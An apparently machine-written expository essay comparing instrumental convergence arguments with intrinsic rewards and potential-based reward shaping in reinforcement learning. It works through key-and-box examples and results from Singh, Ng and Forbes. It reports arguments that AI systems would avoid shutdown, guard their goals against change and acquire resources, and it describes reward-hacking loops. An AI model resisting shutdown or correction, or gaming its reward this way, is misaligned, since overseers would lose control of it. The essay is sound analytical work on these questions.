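# Instrumental Subgoals of Planners and Shaping Terms in Reward Design

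## Subgoals a planner works out and bonuses a designer adds

Instrumental subgoals and intrinsic rewards are two explanations of why an artificial agent might gather information, practise skills, collect resources or try to control its surroundings. The idea of instrumental subgoals, which comes from philosophy and from arguments about advanced artificial intelligence, is that an agent with almost any aim would pursue these things because they are useful. Intrinsic rewards come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Engineers often add a reward for exploring, learning or gaining control, because without it the agent may never find the reward they care about.

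A subgoal that a planner works out and a bonus that a designer adds can lead to the same behaviour. An agent may cross a room to pick up a key because it has worked out that the key opens a door it needs to get through, or because it gets a point for picking up keys. Distinguishing these cases takes some vocabulary, most of it from reinforcement learning.

### Agents, rewards and values

An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Everything outside the agent is its environment. A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that also knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

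A common classroom example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, return to its dock and recharge. It earns 1 for every can and loses 3 whenever the battery dies and somebody must rescue it. A reward like this, which scores what the designer wants done, is called a task reward.

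Most reinforcement learning systems discount delayed rewards. With a discount of 0.9, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A reward of 1 is worth the full 1 if the very next action earns it, 0.9 if it takes two actions, and 0.81 if it takes three. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards after the first, second and third actions, the agent tries to maximise the expected size of

R₁ + 0.9 R₂ + 0.81 R₃ + …

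A discount of 0 would make the agent care only about its next reward, and a discount close to 1 makes it patient.

The value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each state onward. Value depends on how the agent behaves, so the same state can have a lower value under a poor policy than under the best one. A state may give no reward itself and still have a high value because it leads to states with high rewards. An agent that acts well therefore heads for high-value states even when the immediate reward is low.

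For example, suppose that when the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, it has an even chance of being stranded, for a reward of −3, and otherwise finds one can, for a reward of 1. The expected reward of searching is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1. Docking has a reward of 0, but it leaves the robot ready for a safe search, so the best policy is to dock when the battery runs low, unless people bring cans to a waiting robot fairly often.

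In philosophical terms, collecting cans is the robot's final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. Reaching the dock is an instrumental subgoal, pursued only because it helps achieve a final goal. Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as standing for the final goal, but this is a convention, and a trained agent may pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

### Means that serve many ends

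Docking is useful to one robot with one job, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show the same few "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected such systems to model their own workings and improve themselves, to write out their goals as a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) and guard it against change, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

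In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal and however engineers had built the system. He then borrowed the result from economics that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults where the repair takes few enough resources, and so would move towards the behaviour of a rational economic agent. Omohundro argued that the drives follow from this behaviour, whether the system's goal is chess or anything else.

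Omohundro's usual example is chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, then you should try to avoid being turned off. The same argument applies to having more resources, making copies of yourself and improving your algorithms. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

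*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) states that the drives are instrumental subgoals, called drives because they appear in such a wide variety of systems. The paper's chess robot seeks computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It also has an "exploration drive", a tendency to search for new resources before others get to them. The robot explores because it has calculated that exploring will win it more games, although the phrase could have come from a reinforcement learning paper.

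In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may sometimes resist, as with human appetites. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other plans, yet nobody has a drive to do it.

Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means, since a more capable agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. He also claimed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Together, the two theses imply that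 an observer who knows nothing of an agent's final goal could still predict something about its subgoals.

Bostrom sorted the convergent means into five categories, each with limits.

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can do more for that goal if it is still around. It need not care about survival for its own sake.
- Goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to advance its present final goals later if it still has them later, so it has reason to prevent changes to them. Subgoals are another matter, and a sensible agent revises them whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom also listed cases where changing a final goal would pay, for instance when doing so lets an agent make a promise that others will believe.
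- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information improve decisions. But information that could never change any of the agent's decisions has no instrumental value, and learning has costs. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain.
- Technological perfection. Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values, and the agent must weigh that gain against the cost of developing and learning to use it.
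- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, space, time, matter and energy can serve nearly any goal. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources in order to check, again and again, that it really has 32, if the checking cost it nothing.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of these verbal arguments, which gives "purely instrumental" an exact meaning. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and the agent can carry resources from one to another. The agent's utility is a sum with one term for the final state of each region. If a region's term is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region, and any action it takes there can serve only to gather resources for use elsewhere.

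In this model, more resources never take away an option, and they have positive value whenever the agent's best plan includes an action that requires them. Some ways of gathering resources eventually return what they use, as solar panels return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent can gather resources in this way in a region it is indifferent to, using resources its plan had left idle, without lowering its utility. They concede that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. How far the result applies to real systems depends on the model's assumptions, including that the agent finds the best strategy available to it.

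### Rewards for exploring, learning and control

Reinforcement learning engineers arrive at similar behaviour because many tasks rarely give rewards. An agent that starts with no knowledge acts more or less at random, with almost nothing to learn from, until it first gets a reward. If a task takes ten correct moves in a row, with four choices at each, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576).

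One remedy is a shaping term, any quantity the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning, such as a small bonus for getting nearer the exit of a maze. The designer can also use an intrinsic reward, which rewards the agent for its own exploring, learning or control whether or not it has advanced the task. Intrinsic rewards often serve as shaping terms, but they can also be used alone. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether they can lead artificial systems to adapt and to divide up functions without any shared external objective.

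The name comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, rather than for an outside reward. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of behaviour in fruit flies, traces computational curiosity to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published from 1991 onwards, and compares seven current curiosity methods. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify intrinsic rewards. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides them into rewards for acquiring knowledge and rewards for learning skills. Three kinds matter most for comparison with Bostrom's list.

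An agent receives a curiosity reward for meeting something new to it. In one common form, which *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) describes, the reward is proportional to the agent's error in predicting what would happen. The same paper describes a competence reward, which depends on how far the agent got towards a goal it set itself. A control reward, usually called empowerment, is for reaching states where the agent has, in the words of the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "the greatest control over future outcomes".

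The labels overlap. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), for example, treats empowerment as a way of seeking competence. Each kind can be defined by different exact formulas, and the choice of formula affects how closely the reward tracks anything useful.

Even the line between intrinsic and ordinary rewards is uncertain. Barto, Singh and Lewis approached the question through evolution in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* and concluded that no hard and fast features separate the two, and that reward signals lie along a continuum. The word "intrinsic" can also mislead. Philosophers often use it for what an agent values for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, it means that the reward depends on the agent's own exploring, learning or control, and a designer may add such a reward purely as a means of getting the task done.

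### A key and a locked goal

A small example shows the difference. An agent stands in a room with a locked box, and opening the box gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. A key lies one step away, and once the agent has the key, it can open the box with its next action. Picking up the key gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose first that the agent knows all this and plans, meaning that it works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. If it fetches the key and then opens the box, it collects 0 and then 1, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it ignores the key, it never collects more than 0, so it fetches the key. Holding the key has a value of 1 because the next action earns the full reward, and that value comes entirely from the box.

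Without the lock, the agent can open the box with its first action. Going straight to the box is worth 1 and getting the key first is still worth 0.9, so the planner leaves the key on the floor. Its final goal is the same, and only a fact about the room has changed.

The planner need not be certain that the box is locked. Suppose it thinks the box is locked with probability p and can find out only by trying it. If the box is locked, the agent fetches the key, comes back, and collects 1 on its third action, worth 0.81. Trying the box first is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.81, or 1 − 0.19p. Fetching the key first is worth 0.9 whether or not the box is locked. The planner therefore fetches the key first when p is above 0.1/0.19, about 53 per cent.

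Adding more boxes to the room illustrates Bostrom's thesis. Suppose there are ten, one key opens eight of them, and the other two are unlocked. If ten planners each have a different box as their final goal, eight of them will start by fetching the key. An observer who didn't know which planner was in the room could predict that it would fetch the key first, and would usually be right.

A learner trained with a bonus may pick up the key even when the box is unlocked. In the single-box example, suppose the designer gives a bonus b the first time the agent picks up the key in each attempt, and the agent trains long enough to find the policy that maximises task reward plus bonus. When the box is unlocked, the route by way of the key is worth b + 0.9 and going straight to the box is worth 1, so the agent takes the key whenever b is greater than 0.1. With a bonus of 0.15, the detour is worth 1.05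 to the agent, but the discounted task reward falls from 1 to 0.9.

| Room | By way of the key | Without the key | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, no bonus | 0.9 | 0 | Fetch the key |
| Unlocked, no bonus | 0.9 | 1 | Leave the key |
| Locked, bonus b | b + 0.9 | 0 | Fetch the key |
| Unlocked, bonus b | b + 0.9 | 1 | Fetch the key if b > 0.1 |

The figure of 0.1 is 1 minus the discount, which is the value the agent loses from one step of delay. With a discount of 0.99 it shrinks to 0.01, so a smaller bonus is enough to draw a more patient agent off the direct route. If the designer removes the box as well as the lock, the planner has no reason to collect the key, but the learner still collects it for any b above zero.

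The bonus is still useful. In the locked room, it gives an untrained agent something to learn from after one correct action, whereas the task reward comes only after two correct actions in the right order. The trained agent fetches the key just as the planner does, so someone who watched the two only in locked rooms couldn't tell them apart.

Are instrumental subgoals and intrinsic rewards the same thing under different names, or do they only produce the same behaviour in some environments? And can evidence about one bear on the other? For instance, if curiosity bonuses help agents across hundreds of tasks, that might be a reason to expect capable planners to seek information without any bonus, or it might show only what struggling learners need. Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about agents that reason well, while the engineers were trying to help agents that do not yet know anything.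 The two groups seldom discuss each other's work, so answering these questions depends partly on working out what each group's definitions imply.

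## The view that they are different kinds of thing

On one view, instrumental subgoals and intrinsic rewards have little in common beyond the behaviour they produce. An agent pursues a subgoal because of what it leads to, whereas an intrinsic reward is part of what the agent is trying to maximise. This view is a reconstruction, with most of the argument drawn from Bostrom's definitions and a 1999 theorem about reward shaping.

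### Curiosity as an end

Bostrom's example of a convergent goal that nobody has a drive to pursue is filing a tax return. People care about filing only because of its consequences, so if a government abolished income tax, they would stop and wouldn't miss it. Hunger doesn't depend on consequences in this way, and neither does a bonus, which kept the learner fetching the key even when there was nothing to open.

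Bostrom made the same distinction for curiosity. He counted information among the convergent means, but he listed scientific curiosity among the final values that a superintelligence (an agent far more capable than any human) need not share, along with benevolence and a taste for refined culture. An agent might not "value knowledge and understanding for their own sakes", he wrote, in which case it has no general reason to acquire knowledge it can't use. If it has reliable expert advice, it may be indifferent to knowing the same things itself. An agent without curiosity could therefore do a great deal of research and stop once it no longer helped.

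The distinction concerns the role something plays for an agent, so the same thing can be a means for one agent and an end for another. Bostrom observed that survival seems to have some final value for many people but is only a means for some artificial agents. The role can also change over time, as when someone who decides to have a child predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they do not yet.

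In his 2013 essay, Omohundro wrote that instrumental subgoals are "like human or animal drives" in that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He was comparing how dependably the tendencies appear, and he still regarded the subgoals as means, so a defender of the separation can accept the comparison. But it limits what the separation can be used for, because if a means is useful in every situation an agent meets, nobody watching the agent could tell whether it wanted the thing for its own sake.

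### Information that changes no decision

Information is the clearest test case, because decision theory has an exact measure of its usefulness. Bostrom explained in a footnote that the value of information is the expected value of an agent's best decisions with the information, minus the expected value of its best decisions without it. This difference is never negative, and it is zero for information that will not affect any decision.

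Suppose the planner in the key room gives the box a 50% chance of being locked. Its best plan is to try the box first, which is worth 0.905. If it were told at the start whether the box was locked, it would go straight to an unlocked box, worth 1, or fetch the key for a locked one, worth 0.9. The average is 0.95, so the information is worth 0.045. The same information is worth nothing if the planner is already certain about the lock, and learning the box's colour is worth nothing however uncertain the planner is.

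An agent with a curiosity reward could earn reward by finding out the colour. Bostrom noted that the formula rests on assumptions that often fail in the real world, including that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind and that knowledge has no final value. A curiosity reward is designed to break the second assumption.

Reinforcement learning researchers can make the same distinction in their own terms. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the increase in the best possible learner's expected return due to what it has observed so far. Watching hours of television may add a lot of information, but its value is zero if none of it could help the learner earn more reward. Exploring an empty part of a maze has positive value because the learner can then concentrate on the rest.

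*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a simple case to examine how far a bonus can stray from useful information. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection mode reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play mode keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. The agent can observe the alarm itself in both modes.

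Viteri and colleagues worked out which policies collect the most reward under several bonuses.

- Under a reward for surprise, which is larger for observations the agent thought unlikely, every best policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount.
- Under a bonus for observations the agent has rarely seen, every best policy skips it once the reward adds up over 64 steps or more.
- Under an empowerment reward the result is the same. The agent's button presses affect the display, so it earns one bit of empowerment every time the display updates. If it inspects with probability s, it earns (1 − s)/2 bits per step on average, which is highest when it never inspects.

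These results concern the policies that maximise each bonus, which a learning algorithm might never reach. The environment is also artificial. Viteri and colleagues also found bonuses that do better. If a designer rewards reductions in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, and adds up these rewards without discounting, a policy that gathers strictly more evidence always scores higher, as long as the number of possible worlds is finite.

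But even a bonus that tracked evidence perfectly would not be an instrumental subgoal. Whether the answer about the alarm is worth having depends on what the agent has to decide. A mail-sorting robot whose work does not depend on the alarm would gain nothing from inspecting it, but a perfect curiosity bonus would still reward the inspection.

### The bonus as part of the goal

An agent that maximises task reward plus a bonus has, in effect, a final goal made of both. Bostrom's thesis is about what agents would do under a wide range of final goals, including this one, so it applies to the agent, but the bonus is not an example of it. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for getting a key, and the key lies on a high shelf. The agent has reason to fetch a ladder, which is its instrumental subgoal. The key is part of its final goal, just as stamps are part of a stamp collector's. If both agents looked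 for a ladder, that would be evidence that different goals lead to the same means, but the fact that one wants stamps and the other wants a key is not.

The mathematical work on convergence has the same structure. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. Reward functions that include a curiosity bonus are among those the result covers. The result allows exceptions, and a designer could create one by adding a large enough bonus for shutting down.

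The argument relies on the convention that a trained agent pursues the reward it was trained on. It also matters whether the means and ends are the designer's or the agent's. For the designer, the bonus is usually a means and often a temporary one. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one. An agent that maximises its reward does not treat the bonus as a means, because the bonus is part of the total it maximises for as long as the bonus lasts.

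Even if subgoals and shaping terms differ in kind, evidence about one may bear on the other. If designers try a key bonus in a thousand rooms and it speeds up learning in nine hundred, the bonus is still not a subgoal. But its success would be some evidence that keys tend to open things worth opening in those rooms, which is the same fact a planner would derive its subgoal from. This inference assumes that the bonus worked because keys were useful, and not because, say, any bonus would have kept the learner moving about. The separation view gives a reason to check that assumption, but no reason to think it is always false.

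### Shaping that leaves the best policies alone

The bonus discussed so far changes the agent's goal, but not every shaping term does. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a class of terms that a designer can add without changing which policies are best.

The designer first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, in any way at all. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds to the task reward the term

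F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. The agent gains by arriving in a state with a high potential and loses by leaving it. The theorem states that a policy is best for the task reward plus F if and only if it is best for the task reward alone.

The proof works because almost all the shaping terms cancel. Over a long run the agent collects γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. The potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on where the agent started, so it cannot favour one course of action over another.

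Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of course slides on the paper, gives the full proof. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A best policy always takes an action with the highest Q. Since the total consists of the next reward and everything after it,

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

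where E stands for the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. Because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, it can go inside the maximum:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Write Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

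Q̂(s, a) = E[ (R + F) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the first equation again, with the shaped reward R + F in place of R. When rewards and potentials are bounded and the discount is below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the Q of the shaped problem. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the order of the actions and the best policies unchanged. The same subtraction works for any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly best with shaping is nearly best without it.

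In tasks that end, a final state with a nonzero potential leaves one term uncancelled, which gives the agent a reason to finish in states with a high potential. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of each attempt. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any shaping term that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some environment.

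### Dropping the key and picking it up again

Suppose the agent in the key example can now drop the key and earns the bonus b for every pick-up, instead of only once per attempt. It is holding the key in front of the locked box, the discount is 0.9, and opening the box with its next action is worth 1.

If the agent drops the key and picks it up again, it earns nothing for the first action and b for the second. Repeating this forever is worth 0.9b + 0.9³b + … = 0.9b/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74b, which exceeds 1 when b is above about 0.21. Looping once and then opening the box is worth 0.81 + 0.9b, which exceeds 1 at the same threshold. With a bonus of 0.25, the best policy for the shaped reward never opens the box.

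Suppose a potential replaces the bonus, with value Φ when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Dropping the key adds −Φ. Picking it up again adds 0.9Φ, which is worth 0.81Φ after one step of delay. The shaping terms for one loop sum to −0.19Φ.

| What the agent does | Task reward only | Bonus b for each pick-up | Potential Φ for holding the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the box now | 1 | 1 | 1 − Φ |
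| Loops once, then opens the box | 0.81 | 0.81 + 0.9b | 0.81 − Φ |
| Loops for ever | 0 | 4.74b | −Φ |

Each figure in the last column is the task-reward figure minus Φ, as the theorem requires. The shaping would preserve the task even if the loop's sum were positive. If the designer had given the key a negative potential, each loop would add a little reward, but opening the box would add more, and the order would be the same.

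This happens outside toy examples. Klassen's slides cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route the agent prefers. The detour to the key in the unlocked room was an example of this.

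### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping does not change what is best, but in Q-learning it has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each action, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives the shaping term with one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s, and proves that the same experiences change both learners' estimates by the same amounts.

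Suppose holding the key has a potential of 0.5 and all other starting estimates are zero. When the shaped learner picks up the key, it receives a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate for picking up the key moves towards 0.45. The unshaped learner receives no shaping term, but it starts with an estimate of 0.5 for holding the key, so its estimate for picking up the key also moves towards 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Wiewiora's full proof repeats this step by induction.

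The two learners' estimates differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any learner that chooses by comparing the estimates in a state, as nearly all do, will therefore behave the same way under either scheme. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions as unrealistically strict, because the two learners must see the same sequence of samples. This is less restrictive than it sounds for learners of Wiewiora's kind, because they start with the same action probabilities and so are equally likely to have any given series of experiences. The equivalence is weaker for potentials that change over time, which do not reduce to a starting estimate, and for agents that learn a model of their environment, which some forms of shaping provably speed up.

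Wiewiora's result complicates the separation view. A flat bonus for the key changes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas a potential for the key works like an initial belief that having the key is valuable, which experience can correct. If the designer takes the box away, the learner has no lasting reason to fetch the key, as with an instrumental subgoal. Ng and colleagues even suggested using an estimate of the value function as the potential, so that the shaping term approximates the quantity a planner computes. The important distinction is therefore between added rewards that change which policies are best and those that change only what the learner expects at the start. Some of the designer's bonuses are of the second kind, and in this respect they resemble the planner's subgoals.

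### Converting curiosity bonuses

Most exploration bonuses lack the potential-based form and can change the best policy. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these include bonuses for rarely visited states, bonuses for prediction error, and random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for observations on which one neural network fails to predict the output of another, fixed one. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that the same is true of E3B and NovelD, which reward novelty within a single attempt.

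Since 2024 several groups have tried to give such bonuses the potential-based form. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a method called PBIM. The agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step of the attempt, when the method deducts the whole discounted total. They proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged as long as each bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions. The deduction comes late so that the agent doesn't quickly learn that the bonus is worthless in the long run. A planner that knew all the rules would anticipate the deduction and ignore the bonus from the start.

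One test of PBIM used DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for entering a state shrank with each visit during the attempt, from α to α/2, α/3 and so on. With such a bonus, an agent may do better by waiting. Each step of waiting loses 1 − γ through discounting, so the agent gains whenever the next bonus for staying in place is larger. With α at 0.025 and a discount of 0.995, the loss is 0.005, and the bonuses for the second, third and fourth visits to a tile all exceed it.

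At those settings, the agent with the plain bonus needed 6.07 million training steps to reach a stable policy and then took 62.0 steps per attempt, while the PBIM agent needed 1.26 million and took 51.2. An agent with no bonus never learned the task. PBIM worked only after Forbes and colleagues also subtracted the average bonus at each step. Otherwise, the learner tended to associate the end of an attempt with large losses. PBIM's benefit mostly disappeared where the bonus seldom changed the best policy (α = 0.005 and a discount of 0.99). There, the agent with the plain bonus learned fastest, and the agent with no bonus found the shortest route.

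Other conversions vary the potential or the timing of the deduction. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised PBIM to deductions at any later step and proved that this covers every potential-based term. Lidayan and colleagues defined potentials over everything the agent has observed, such as the number of different states it has visited. They proved that if such a potential is bounded and never falls, a learner cannot settle on a policy that maximises the shaped reward at the expense of the real one. They also converted a curiosity bonus to this form to stop agents fixating on random television noise. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses a measure of how much two states differ in ways relevant to the task as its potential, and proves that the best policies stay the same.

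The conversions can hurt performance in harder environments. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely score without an intrinsic reward. PBIM never scored. Its final deduction grows exponentially with the length of the attempt, and with a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonuses. Deducting each bonus one step after it is given avoided this growth but still did significantly worse than plain RND. A third method, PIES, gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. Its scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered.

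The theorem is about which policies are best, and an agent in Montezuma's Revenge is far from finding them. Such an agent learned better with a bonus that distorted the goal than with versions that did not. Forbes and colleagues then tried a less restrictive correction, ADOPS, which needs no potential. It estimates future task reward and future bonus separately, and adjusts the bonus only when it would reverse the task's own ranking of a good and a bad action. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training settles only on stable policies. A variant that phased in the correction gradually beat plain RND (p = 0.038, 20 runs each).

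Empowerment is the hardest bonus to turn into a harmless first guess. PBIM and its generalisation offer no guarantee for most empowerment rewards, because these depend partly on what the agent does later. ADOPS allows such rewards, but the Montezuma's Revenge experiments used only RND. Yet Forbes and colleagues, in the same 2024 paper that leaves empowerment out of the guarantee, explained why designers reward it. Across all possible environments and rewards, agents that keep their options open earn more on average than agents that go somewhere they can't return from. As proof they cited Turner and colleagues, whose theorems were an attempt to make instrumental convergence precise. Designers can therefore defend an empowerment bonus with an argument much like Bostrom's.

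## The view that both reflect what is useful in most environments

A second view is that instrumental subgoals and shaping terms overlap because both reflect what is useful in most environments. Keys open doors in many buildings, and an animal that has run out of water can do little else until it finds some. A planner discovers such facts when it works out how to reach its goal. Engineers and natural selection can build the same facts into a learner's reward, because learners rewarded for getting keys or water often do better. The learner then wants the key for its own sake, while the planner wants it only as a means to its goal, but both seek keys because keys open doors in many buildings.

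The link to Omohundro and Bostrom is a reconstruction. Its main evidence comes from a group of researchers who asked where rewards come from, mostly with animals in mind, and did not discuss instrumental convergence.

### Searching for a good reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. The first is the score that the designer or evolution cares about, which they called fitness. The second is the reward that the agent learns from. They then treated the choice of reward as a search problem. Take a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a collection of environments. Give the agent one of the rewards, put it in an environment drawn at random, let it learn for a whole lifetime, and add up the fitness it earned. After many repetitions for every candidate, the winner is the optimal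 reward function:

r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of one lifetime of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over environments and lifetimes.

The search for an optimal reward always includes the fitness-based reward, which is given only when the agent's fitness increases, so the optimal reward can never do worse than this one. The fitness-based reward would be good enough for an agent with unlimited time, a stable environment and a learning method sure to find the best policy. But an agent with a short lifetime may gain more fitness if it is rewarded for something that merely leads to fitness.

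Singh and colleagues expected the search over rewards to capture what all the environments have in common, and the agent's own learning to capture what is specific to its environment.

In the simplest demonstration by Singh and colleagues, food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking itself adds nothing. But the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 on each step. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for being thirsty. The best penalty was 0.04, and performance fell quickly on either side. Agents with too large a thirst penalty drank plenty but ate too little.

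A planner whose goal is to eat would treat getting water as an instrumental subgoal, because thirst prevents eating wherever the food is. The search over reward functions made water part of the reward for the same reason.

### Paying for opened boxes

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, looked for a reward that resembles play. The environment was a 6 × 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners, so there were six possible environments. Each agent kept the same one for life.

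A closed box contained food. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent could eat only on that step. After that the box was fully open and the food had escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Only eating affected fitness, and each meal added 1. The agent was satiated for one step after each meal and hungry the rest of the time.

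The agent used Q-learning with a discount of 0.99. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the two boxes, and none could depend on the agent's location. They estimated each function's fitness by averaging over 200 sampled environments, tuning the learning rate and the amount of random exploration separately for each function.

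The experiment had two versions. In the constant condition, closed boxes held food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could earn any fitness during that time.

In both conditions the best reward function produced more meals than the best fitness-based one. These are the values the search found:

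| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
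| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gives the agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, even if it then fails to eat. In the step condition, opening a box only reduces a penalty. The agent gets −0.01 on the step when a box is half-open and −0.05 on all other steps when it is hungry.

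This small difference kept agents opening boxes through 10,000 steps without food. When the food arrived, they already knew how to reach and open the boxes, and their fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward had to start learning at step 10,000.

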